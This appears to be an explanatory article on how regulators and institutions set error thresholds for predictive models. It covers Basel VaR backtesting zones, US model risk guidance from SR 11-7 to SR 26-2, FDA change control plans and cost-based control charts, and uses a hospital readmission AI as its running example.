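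The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors whose standards national regulators adopt, fixed both the band and the response in advance. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) acknowledges that backtesting, the comparison of past predictions with actual outcomes, can't identify every bad model without also raising false alarms about many good ones. The Committee still preferred a clear framework, "though limited and imperfect", to one that relied purely on judgment or gave banks no incentive to improve. Each bank knows the consequence of a given result beforehand and can't negotiate the limit after a bad year.

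### Counting exceptions

The Basel rules test a bank model's value-at-risk (VaR), a predicted loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If a bank states a VaR of $50 million one evening and its portfolio loses $60 million the next day, that day is an exception. VaR is in effect a one-sided interval with 99% coverage. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model has 2.5 exceptions on average.

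Traders keep buying and selling after the bank has calculated its VaR, so the day's actual result partly reflects positions that weren't included in the calculation. Under the current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks also calculate a hypothetical result, the profit or loss if the previous evening's portfolio had stayed the same. They count the exceptions for each result and report the larger count. A day on which the bank can't produce a figure also counts as an exception.

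The number of exceptions determines the zone, and the zone determines a multiplier that regulators apply to the model's risk figure when they calculate required capital:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.22% (for 4) |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 95.88% |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 98.63% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 99.60% |
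| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 99.89% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 99.97% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 99.99% (for 10) |

The penalties are meant to offset the model's underestimate of risk. With five exceptions in 250 days, the VaR appears to cover 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations from the mean and the 98th lies 2.05, so the bank's figure is too small by a factor of about 1.13. Multiplying the base multiplier of 1.50 by 1.13 gives 1.70. The same calculation gives 1.83 for seven exceptions and 1.99 for ten, close to the values in the table. The Committee also took into account that real trading losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution.

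In the amber zone, called yellow in 1996, the higher multiplier applies by default, and the bank must prove that its model is sound. The 1996 document sorts possible explanations by how much they count against the model. A programming error, such as dividing by 250 instead of 225, is among the most serious, while imprecision about some instruments is less so. Bad luck and unexpected market movements may not count against the model at all, and the Committee did not want to punish banks for them. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically or can disallow the model. Supervisors can also disallow a model in the amber zone if its basic integrity is in serious doubt.

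### Why one limit wasn't enough

If exceptions are independent, the chance that an accurate model has exactly $k$ of them is

$$P(X = k) = \binom{250}{k}\, 0.01^k \, 0.99^{250-k}$$

Adding up these probabilities from five upwards gives 10.8%, the share of accurate models that a cut-off at five would reject. The same sum with 0.03 in place of 0.01 describes a model that covers only 97% of days. It has at least five exceptions 87.2% of the time, so a cut-off at five would wrongly accept it in the other 12.8%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives these error rates for every cut-off up to 15. Here are four of them:

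| Reject the model at | Accurate models rejected | 98% coverage accepted | 97% coverage accepted | 95% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

Moving the cut-off from five to seven nearly eliminates false rejections, but it triples the share of 97% models that pass. These models understate losses by more than their coverage suggests. The 97th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.88 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.33 for the 99th, so a bank could state a loss about a fifth too low and still cover 97% of days.

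Because no row of the table keeps both kinds of error low, the Committee rejected a single threshold and used two, each with its own response. The amber zone starts at the smallest number $k$ for which an accurate model has $k$ or fewer exceptions at least 95% of the time, and the red zone starts where that probability reaches 99.99%. For 250 days these points are five and ten. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of reaching amber, as the table shows. This is more than 5% because five exceptions already count as amber. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one led to a bank losing its model, but most lead to a moderate surcharge and a chance for the bank to explain the exceptions.

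### The same zones for readmissions

The Committee's guidance extends the two points to other sample sizes, and the same arithmetic works outside banking. If a hospital has 500 discharges a month and a stated readmission risk of 10%, the chance of 61 or fewer readmissions is 95.3%, and 77 is the lowest count for which the chance of that many or fewer passes 99.99%. The hospital would accept up to 60 readmissions, ask for an explanation from 61 to 76 (the amber zone), and act automatically from 77. Shewhart's upper limit of 70 falls inside the amber zone.

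A sound system would reach 61 in about 6% of months and 77 in about one month in 10,000. If the true risk rose to 13%, about 28% of months would still be green, 66% would be amber and 7% red. The amber zone makes the scheme more sensitive than a single strict limit, as long as someone investigates each amber month.

Bank supervisors review the past year's results each quarter. If the hospital did the same, with 6,000 discharges and 600 expected readmissions, amber would start at 638 readmissions (10.6%) and red at 688 (11.5%), compared with 12.2% and 15.4% for a single month. As with Shewhart's limits, the tolerated error depends on the number of cases. The Basel zones avoid this variation because every bank has about 250 trading days a year. A regulator who wanted uniform zones for hospitals of different sizes would have to decide whether to equalise the false alarm rate or the harm to patients.

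The zones also flag only underestimates of risk. If a system predicted a 12% readmission rate when the true rate was 10%, it would predict 60 readmissions and about 50 would occur. The system would stay in the green zone indefinitely, while nurses phoned patients who didn't need a call.

### Limits for each trading desk

A bank-wide count can hide a bad model on one trading desk, so the current standard also tests each desk. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99th percentile, or more than 30 at the 97.5th, the bank can no longer use its model for that desk and must calculate the desk's capital with the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators. If the desks that still qualify for internal models account for less than 10% of the bank's total market risk capital, the whole bank loses its right to use them.

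These limits are very loose. An accurate desk model would average 2.5 exceptions a year at the 99th percentile and would exceed 12 about twice in a million years. The Committee's error table shows that a model covering only 95% of days, with five times as many exceptions as it should have, would still have 12 or fewer in 51.8% of years. The second limit catches some models that the first misses. Still, the desk test looks designed to avoid disqualifying good models, presumably because losing a model costs much more than a surcharge.

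A second test, the profit-and-loss attribution test, detects simplifications in the model that a count of exceptions could miss. Risk models must value a whole portfolio under many scenarios, so they often leave out some market variables or use approximate prices. For each of the past 250 days, the bank compares the hypothetical profit or loss from the systems traders use to price their positions with the profit or loss on the same positions from the risk model's own pricing. A hospital could similarly compare a simplified version of its readmission model with the full one on the same patients.

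The test has two parts. For the Spearman correlation, the bank ranks the 250 days from worst to best under each set of figures and calculates the correlation of the ranks. A high value means that the two systems agree about which days were bad. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions:

$$KS = \max_x \left| F_{\text{risk}}(x) - F_{\text{hyp}}(x) \right|$$

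Here $F(x)$ is the share of days with a result of $x$ or less. A risk model that halved every gain and loss would have a perfect rank correlation of 1, but the gap would show that its distribution was too narrow.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | | Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and | below 0.09 | Model stays in use |
| Amber | all other results | | | Model stays in use with a capital surcharge |
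| Red | below 0.70 | or | above 0.12 | Standardised approach |

A disqualified desk gets its model back only when it reaches the green zone of the attribution test and has also met the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months. A desk with a correlation of 0.75, which is in the amber zone, can keep a model it already has but can't regain one it has lost. This gap between the two standards stops a desk near the boundary from moving in and out of approval every quarter. For a desk to requalify, the bank must keep running the disqualified model in the background, because the tests use its results. A hospital that withdrew an AI system could likewise keep recording its predictions without showing them to staff.

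### Three objections

The first objection is that the count has little power against moderate errors, and the table of error rates is the best evidence for it. A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it has a 44% chance of finishing the year in the green zone and only a 3% chance of reaching red. Detection is also slow. If coverage fell overnight from 99% to 97%, the expected number of exceptions in the one-year window would take about 125 trading days, or half a year, to reach five. A loss of $51 million against a VaR of $50 million also counts the same as a loss of $500 million. Under the 1996 document, supervisors should take the size of the excess into account, but the thresholds don't depend on it.

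The probabilities also assume that exceptions are independent, but in practice they cluster. Anderson and Mawhirter (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, report that exceptions in the past ten business days help predict further ones, especially during the crisis. When markets turn volatile, a model that relies on the past year of prices can be wrong for days in a row for a single reason. Accurate models are then more likely to reach ten exceptions than the 99.99% point implies. The 1996 document already noted that ten exceptions caused by one change in the market might deserve a different response from ten separate failures. The hospital would have the same problem during a flu outbreak.

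The last objection is that banks have a reason to overstate their risk, because the rules penalize them only for having too many exceptions. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges this incentive and cites earlier research that found banks' VaRs overly conservative both before and after the 2008 financial crisis.

The multiplier alone probably doesn't explain why a bank would overstate its risk. With normally distributed results, stating a VaR 10% above the accurate figure cuts the chance of five or more exceptions from 10.8% to about 1%. But it also raises the risk figure by 10% every year, whereas the expected surcharge for an accurate model averages less than 2%. The bank is more likely to be avoiding the investigation and the embarrassment. An AI vendor could be much more tempted to overstate risk, because it may lose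 nothing by doing so. A regulator who copied the Basel zones for such products would also need to set a minimum number of exceptions.

### The burst of exceptions in March 2020

The market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic was the kind of shock that the Committee had described in 1996. On its worst day the S&P 500 index of US shares fell 12%, about twice the fall on a one-in-a-hundred day during the 2007–2009 crisis. Abboud and colleagues at the Federal Reserve collected data from nine of the largest US banks, which had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020. That was an average of 6.3 each, which put the average bank in the amber zone after only three months. If applied unchanged, the rules would have raised capital requirements across the industry by $3.3 billion, or 9% of all capital held against market risk.

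To find out whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues ran six versions of two standard forecasting methods on a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best versions, which adjust quickly to new volatility, had 6 exceptions over the same quarter, and the worst had 11. The banks' models therefore did about as well as the best versions, even though the banks' portfolios were much more complicated. Abboud and colleagues note that if banks had been overstating their VaR beforehand, this would have kept their exception counts down and made the comparison less reliable.

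US regulators first froze each bank's multiplier at its level of 31 December 2019. They then removed all exceptions from 6 to 27 March. They kept exceptions outside these dates because they traced most of them to month-end revaluations or to risks particular to one bank. Other authorities gave banks relief in different ways. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks offset the higher multiplier with lower requirements for risks that VaR doesn't cover. The European Central Bank temporarily cut a separate multiplier, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Announces Capital Requirements Relief for Market Risk* (2020). The Swiss regulator FINMA granted a temporary exemption.

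The main worry was that the penalty would make the crisis worse, because banks that need more capital just after heavy losses may lend and trade less. This is a good reason to suspend the surcharge, but the banks' VaR figures in March 2020 were still too low, whether or not anyone could have produced better ones. A hospital in a similar position should consider whether its predictions were accurate separately from whether to suspend the response. If a pandemic pushed readmissions from 50 a month to 80, staff would need to know that the stated 10% was wrong, even if no other model would have done better. The case for suspending the response is also weaker for a hospital, because withdrawing a readmission score doesn't usually make a pandemic worse.

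Supporters of fixed rules can point out that the zones forced an investigation. The surcharge would have taken effect automatically unless regulators acted, so they had to collect evidence and set dates for the exemption. The episode also shows a limit of committing in advance. The Committee had promised "automatic and non-discretionary" increases in the red zone except in the most extraordinary circumstances, and banks now know that regulators will waive penalties when many banks fail the backtest at the same time.

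Under the current standard's desk-level tests, supervisors may let desks keep their models if a market shock causes accurate models at several banks to fail, provided that the banks update the models as quickly as practicable. Simultaneous failures are useful evidence of an outside cause because banks build their models separately. Simultaneous failures at fifty hospitals using the same AI product would be much weaker evidence, since a single fault in the product could cause them all.

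### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Bank-wide backtesting with three zones has been in use since the late 1990s. The desk-level limits and the attribution test come from a later reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. Regulators have been slow to adopt this reform and have readily softened it. Canada and Japan have implemented it. Britain plans to apply the reform's standardised approach from 2027 and its rules for internal models from 2028.

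The EU has kept the attribution test but removed its consequences for now. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on 4 June, banks may keep using models for desks that fail the test until the end of 2029. The Commission explains that several desks had trouble passing, though their failures didn't necessarily indicate faulty models, and that other jurisdictions had already made the test a monitoring tool. The relief is to start on 1 January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Wilkes (2026) reports in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* that the European Banking Authority is discussing further changes to the test.

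US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 that would make the standardised approach the default and allow models only on approved desks that pass quarterly tests, including an attribution test (Simpson Thacher, 2026). The Federal Reserve is due to vote on final rules on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

Many banks have decided that a model isn't worth the effort. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both chose the standardised approach. Risk managers expect the reforms to increase the use of models only slightly, according to *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026). The attribution test is only part of the reason. The Commission describes another requirement, extra capital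 for risks with too few observed prices, as a key obstacle. But a bank has little reason to maintain a model that it may lose through a false alarm when it can avoid every test by using the regulator's formula.

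## Thresholds that institutions set for themselves

The Basel Committee could give every bank the same zones because every VaR model predicts the same kind of event over about 250 trading days a year. Most models are less alike. One bank may use models to predict mortgage defaults, detect card fraud and value property. Their outcomes take anywhere from days to years to arrive, and their errors do different kinds of damage. A single regulatory limit for all of them would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

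Alternatively, each institution can write its own thresholds, make them stricter where more depends on the model, and have people who didn't build the model challenge them. The best argument for this is that the operator knows how people use the predictions. The hospital in the running example knows whether a predicted 10% risk decides who gets a follow-up call or only helps managers plan beds. The operator can also choose a measure that suits the decision, whereas the Basel zones depend only on the number of exceptions.

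### What US regulators asked for in 2011

On 4 April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known to bankers as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same text, with technical changes, in 2017 as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance contains no numerical limit. Banks could instead derive an acceptable level of error from how past outcomes had scattered around the predictions.

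A hospital could do this with its monthly readmission counts. If $O_i$ is the observed and $E_i$ the expected count in month $i$, the typical gap over $n$ past months is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(O_i - E_i)^2}$$

Suppose $s$ is 8.5 patients over 24 months. This is more than the 6.7 that chance alone would produce if patients were independent, perhaps because flu outbreaks sent groups of them back together. A band of $2s$ either side of 50 would accept 33 to 67 readmissions and allow for the outbreaks without anyone having to model them.

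The method fails if the history includes a period when the model was already wrong. If the true risk was 10% in the first of those two years and 13% in the second, $s$ would be about 12.8 and the band would run from 25 to 75. An average month at 13% has 65 readmissions, which is within the band, so the hospital would treat the fault as normal. Someone, preferably not the model's owner, has to check that the model was sound during the reference period.

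Under SR 11-7, banks were to redevelop a model if outcomes fell "consistently" outside the acceptable range. A single bad month didn't require redevelopment, but banks were to investigate discrepancies that were significant in size or frequency and determine whether the model had left out something important or had the wrong form, or whether the errors were due to chance. The regulators didn't define "consistently", so each bank had to decide how many breaches in how many months would count.

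For models that predict events years away, such as defaults on long loans, the regulators wanted early-warning measures that start soon after the model goes into use, in addition to full backtesting later. The hospital could count patients who return within a week, who might normally make up 18 of the expected 50. If the risk of returning rose by 30%, the weekly figure would average 23.4, which is 1.3 standard deviations above normal, while the full count would average 65, which is 2.2 above. The weekly figure arrives about three weeks sooner but is weaker evidence, so it is better used as a supplement to the full count.

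### Overrides and side-by-side tests

Staff often overrule a model, and the 2011 guidance treated these overrides as evidence about the model. Banks were to record overrides, study the reasons for them, and track how they turned out. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant that the model needed revision.

Override records can reveal errors that a monthly total hides. Suppose nurses decide that 40 of the month's 500 patients are at much higher risk than the stated 10%, and 12 of those 40 return. Another 38 return among the remaining 460. The total is 50, exactly as predicted, so a chart of monthly counts would show no problem. But if the 40 patients had really had a 10% risk, 12 or more of them would return only about once in 2,600 months. The nurses evidently have information that the model lacks, such as who lives alone.

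When a bank revised a model, SR 11-7 called for "parallel outcomes analysis", testing the old and revised versions against the same outcomes. If the revised version didn't do better, the bank was to expect that it would probably need further changes, or even a complete redesign, before replacing the old one.

A test of whether recalibration has improved a model's predictions needs enough cases. Suppose the true readmission risk has risen to 13% and a hospital uses the Brier score to compare the old prediction of 10% with a recalibrated 13%. The recalibrated prediction scores better whenever more than 11.5% of patients return. With one month of new outcomes, it would still score worse about one time in six, despite being correct. With four months, it would score worse about one time in 40. The outcomes must also be new, because the months that prompted the recalibration will favour the recalibrated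 prediction.

Banks were to review every model at least once a year to see whether it was working as intended. They could do a full validation less often, as long as they did it at a fixed interval.

The guidance called its main safeguard "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who have an incentive to find a model's faults, the competence to recognise them, and enough influence to get the model changed. The regulators didn't want to rely on a model's users for this. They observed that users seldom question a result that works to their advantage, and may think a model is safe simply because decisions based on it have turned out well.

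### What the 2026 guidance kept

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites 15 years of supervisory experience and industry feedback. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is much shorter and drops several of the specific practices.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
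|---|---|---|
| Limits | The bank's "predetermined thresholds of acceptability" | The bank's "established performance thresholds" |
| After persistent breaches | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |
| Review of each model | At least yearly | No fixed interval |
| Staff overrides | Record and analyse them | No mention |
| Old and revised models side by side | Test both against outcomes | No mention |
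| Banks concerned | Generally above $1 billion in assets, in the FDIC's version | Mostly above $30 billion |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

The change from "is" to "may be" matters most for tolerance bands. Suppose the hospital were a bank and its count stayed near 65 for a year when 50 was expected. Under the 2011 text, it could choose among three remedies but doing nothing would have gone against the guidance, whereas the 2026 text would allow it to consider the remedies and choose none.

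That can be the right decision. A model can be clearly miscalibrated at high risks without affecting anyone's treatment, as in the heart attack data of Riley and colleagues. Rebuilding every such model would waste money and might introduce new errors. But the softer wording also suits an institution that would rather not act, and the new guidance says only in general terms that documentation helps to track responses and exceptions. A hospital that borrows this wording should also require a written reason for leaving a persistent breach alone.

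SR 26-2 is also explicitly unenforceable. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. In a separate enforcement policy, the OCC (2026) has told examiners to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. Examiners will probably challenge fewer lenient thresholds as a result, because a lenient threshold looks like a policy concern until it costs the bank money.

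Supporters see the change as overdue. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says that SR 11-7 was designed to fight the risk of using bad models and that SR 26-2 recognises the risk of not using models. The yearly review had also caused confusion. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, the agency had to explain in 2025 that community banks didn't need to validate their models every year.

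### Stricter bands where more depends on the model

Both versions tell banks to watch a model more strictly the greater its materiality, which is the bankers' term for how much depends on it. In SR 26-2, materiality combines exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio a model affects, with purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. A bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list, monitor its performance and notice if people start using it for something more important.

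Institutions use such tiers mainly because staff can investigate only so many alarms. Imagine a hospital group with 100 well-calibrated models, each covering 500 cases a month with a predicted risk of 10%. If every model had a monthly band of 37 to 63 events, staff would get about four false alarms a month. A band of 30 to 70 would reduce that to about one every four months, but staff would miss more real changes. Using the narrow band for the 20 most important models and the wide one for the other 80 would produce about one false alarm a month, usually from one of those 20.

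A model's tier can also change even if the model itself stays the same. If the hospital started using a bed-planning score to decide which patients get home visits, an error that used to leave a few beds empty could leave a sick patient without care.

### The systems that SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 covers AI models that make conventional statistical predictions. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns about AI agents on their own. The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December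 2026.

By June, bank examiners had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its examiners, Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

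The OCC went further on 4 November, when it announced a framework for its own examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the US government's new term for AI, so the framework also covers ordinary systems. The OCC ranks systems by the consequences of failure, how much they do on their own and how closely people oversee them. By this standard, a simple rule-based program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

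The OCC's framework continues the 2011 approach to thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that banks may adapt their metrics, thresholds and escalation to a system's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Covering rare events is useful because a system with an excellent average can still make a ruinous payment. But the framework sets no numerical limits and creates no new expectations for banks, so it mainly helps them anticipate what an examiner might ask.

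### Acceptance criteria for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers write their own criteria, but it approves them first. Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before making a significant change to an authorised AI device. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and can then make them without a new application. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

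In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommended that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes, which may differ between hospitals to suit their patients. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including acceptance criteria fixed in advance and any triggers for retraining, such as drift in the data. The third covers the benefits and risks of the changes.

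The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the training data and compare each new version with both the latest version and the original device. The comparison with the original is a sensible addition to the SR 11-7 guidance for banks. If each version were allowed to detect 1 percentage point fewer cases than the last, five updates could lower detection by 5 points even though each passed its own test. When a change fails the criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. If the cause is unrelated to the plan itself, the manufacturer may run the tests again.

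These commitments are binding. If a manufacturer departs from its authorised plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized. The manufacturer therefore can't lower a threshold after a new version has failed to meet it.

But a plan mostly governs how good a new version must be, and much less when the old one must be withdrawn. The FDA doesn't count it as a departure from the plan if a manufacturer decides not to make a planned change. If drift triggers retraining and the retrained version fails, the manufacturer could therefore keep the drifting version on the market without departing from the plan. The manufacturer's surveillance procedures and other device rules have to deal with that case.

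In September 2025, the FDA asked companies and hospitals what triggers a closer assessment of an AI device, and how they define and respond to worsening performance. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which don't predict how a device will behave as clinical practice changes. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA described the request as neither draft nor final guidance, and the questions suggest that it didn't yet have a standard answer.

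### Duties in Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on the developers and operators of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developers have defined beforehand. Under Article 72, they must monitor a system's performance for as long as it is in use, in proportion to its risk. If they have reason to think that a system doesn't comply with the Act, Article 20 requires them to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Operators must also monitor a system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

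The Act lets developers set their own thresholds, as SR 11-7 let banks. But developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and a fall well below that figure would presumably be a reason to act. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

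Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has kept a bank rule closer to the old American one, which US agencies have since relaxed. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use internal models for capital requirements. The regulator expects these banks to sort their models into tiers, monitor them against thresholds for acceptable performance, and have a process for dealing with breaches.

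### A policy for the readmission system

A threshold policy has to connect each result with a response, a person and a deadline. Here is one that the hospital could write, assuming that nurses use the score to choose whom to call after discharge:

| Result | Response | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monthly count below 37 or above 63 | Check the data, recent changes in care and any outbreak, and record the findings | The system's owner | 10 working days |
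| A CUSUM total above 22, for either a rise or a fall | Recalibrate, or write down why not | Independent panel | 30 days |
| Nurses' overrides that predict returns better than the system over a quarter | Find out what they know and consider retraining | Independent panel | Next quarterly meeting |
| A revised version that fails to beat the current one on four months of new outcomes | Don't release it; retrain or withdraw | Independent panel | 30 days |
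| A monthly count of 100 or more | Withdraw the score from staff, but keep recording its predictions | Medical director | Same day |

The first row would produce a false alarm about every two years, which is tolerable because the response is only a short check. The CUSUM is the chart from the section on control charts, with a second chart added to detect falls in risk. The two charts together would produce a false alarm roughly once in 23 years, and they would detect a rise in the true risk to 13% after about three months on average. A false alarm from the CUSUM does more harm than one from the first row, because recalibrating a system that is working well makes it worse.

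Besides the table, the policy should define a readmission and specify when the count is final, because a patient discharged on the 31st can still return near the end of the next month. It should explain why the hospital chose 12% as the smallest rise worth catching quickly. It should also state who can change a threshold and from what date a change applies. The panel should include a statistician and a doctor who neither bought the system nor manage the staff who use it.

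### Who can move the limit

An institution that sets its own limit can make it too lenient at the start or loosen it later. The second is harder to spot because each change can have a plausible reason. Suppose the true risk has risen to 13% and the first month's count is 66. The owner blames a cold winter and raises the limit from 63 to 70, which cuts the chance of another alarm the next month from 57% to 23%. An owner who does this after every breach may never have to act.

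Some changes are legitimate, though, and freezing every number would cause false alarms. If the hospital closed a wing and discharged 300 patients a month instead of 500, a band of 37 to 63 would no longer make sense. The hospital can solve this by fixing a formula instead of a number. If the band is two standard deviations either side of the expected count, the limits for 300 patients would be 20 and 40, and nobody would need to use discretion. For other changes, the hospital could apply the new limit only to future months and keep reporting results against the old one for a year, so that the panel could see any breaches the change had hidden.

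Institutions usually guard against lenient thresholds by having someone independent challenge them, but a small institution may not have such a person. A hospital's only statistician may well have helped to choose the system. SR 11-7 allowed developers and users to do some of the validation if an independent person then reviewed it critically. SR 26-2 emphasises the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' position in the organisation. That is reasonable, but a model's owner can still overrule a rigorous reviewer who reports to them.

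The FDA's plans offer better protection because manufacturers submit their criteria to an outside party before the results arrive. Manufacturers still write the criteria, so they can tailor them to the device, but they can't quietly revise them. A hospital without such a regulator could give its policy to its vendor, insurer or board. The hospital could still set a lenient limit at the start, but there would be a dated record of who chose it.

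Publishing thresholds would help outsiders compare them. Researchers could judge the banks' VaR models in March 2020 because all the banks counted exceptions the same way and reported them to regulators. Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 calls for banks to publish the thresholds for their other models, or how often those models breach them, so outsiders can't tell whether one bank's band is twice as wide as another's. The FDA, by contrast, recommends that public summaries of a device include the performance requirements that any planned change must meet.

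## Bands set from the costs of error and of intervention

The hospital has to explain in its policy why 12% is the smallest rise in risk worth catching quickly. It can derive that number if it knows roughly what an error costs each month and what a review costs. A discrepancy then matters when the expected cost of leaving it alone exceeds the cost of acting on it, whether or not it is statistically significant. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) proposes the same rule for deciding when to retrain a model, in place of weekly schedules and drift alarms.

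### Duncan's model of a control chart

Shewhart doubted that anyone could calculate the best limit exactly. In 1956 the statistician A. J. Duncan published a model that does calculate it, given a list of costs. Mortarino (2009), in *Duncan's model for X̄-control charts*, sets the model out in full. A process starts out sound and at some random moment shifts by a known amount. Inspectors take samples at regular intervals until the chart gives an alarm, and engineers then find and repair the cause. Duncan counted four kinds of cost over this cycle:

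| Cost in Duncan's model | Counterpart for the readmission system |
|---|---|
| Taking samples: a fixed amount $b$ each time, plus $c$ per item | Collecting and checking outcomes |
| Searching for a cause after a false alarm, $S$ | A review that finds nothing wrong |
| Finding and repairing a real cause, $W$ | A review followed by recalibration or retraining |
| Income lost per hour while the process is off target, $M$ | Harm per month from wrong predictions |

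Dividing the total by the average length of a cycle gives the loss per hour:

$$L = \frac{MB + SF + W}{1/\lambda + B} + \frac{b + cn}{h}$$

Here $1/\lambda$ is the average time before the shift, $B$ is the average time the process then runs off target, and $F$ is the average number of false alarms in a cycle. Inspectors take $n$ items every $h$ hours. Wider limits reduce $F$ and increase $B$. The engineer chooses the limit, sample size and interval that together minimize $L$.

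The hospital can do this for its monthly count. Suppose the true risk jumps from 10% to 13% about once in three years. Until someone notices, the error costs $12,000 a month, and a needless review costs $20,000. Repair takes two weeks after the alarm. Sampling and repair costs hardly vary with the limit, so the table omits them.

| Highest monthly count accepted | Average loss per month |
|---|---|
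| 56 | $3,500 |
| 63 | $1,030 |
| 65 | $910 |
| 67 | $960 |
| 70 | $1,320 |

A limit of 65 costs the hospital the least and is tighter than Shewhart's 70. Most of the cost would come from false alarms at 56 and from undetected errors at 70.

### Errors that change a decision

Duncan's model assigns the same cost to every hour a process is off target. This suits a machine that makes defective parts, but a wrong probability does harm only if it changes what someone does. Suppose nurses call every patient whose predicted risk is at least 10%. If the AI predicts 30% for a patient whose true risk is 20%, the nurses still call, as they should. But if it predicts 9% for a patient whose true risk is 12%, the patient misses a call that the hospital would have wanted to make.

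Net benefit measures this kind of loss. If $t$ is the risk at which the decision changes, then

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $TP$ is the number of patients called who would have returned, $FP$ is the number called who wouldn't have, and $N$ is the number of all patients. The last fraction is the cost of a needless call, in units of the benefit of a useful one. At a threshold of 10% it is one ninth, because someone who is only just willing to call patients with a 10% risk accepts nine needless calls for each useful one. For a model that predicts psychiatric emergencies, *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* uses a threshold that values a false alarm at about one eleventh of a true one.

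It follows that a wrong decision about a patient whose true risk is $r$ costs

$$\frac{|r-t|}{1-t}$$

For the patients with a true risk of 12%, that is a loss of 0.022 useful calls each, or 2.2 per 100 patients. An error causes a loss only when it puts the stated risk and the true risk on opposite sides of the threshold. In practice, most such errors involve patients near the threshold, where, as *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes, net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration.

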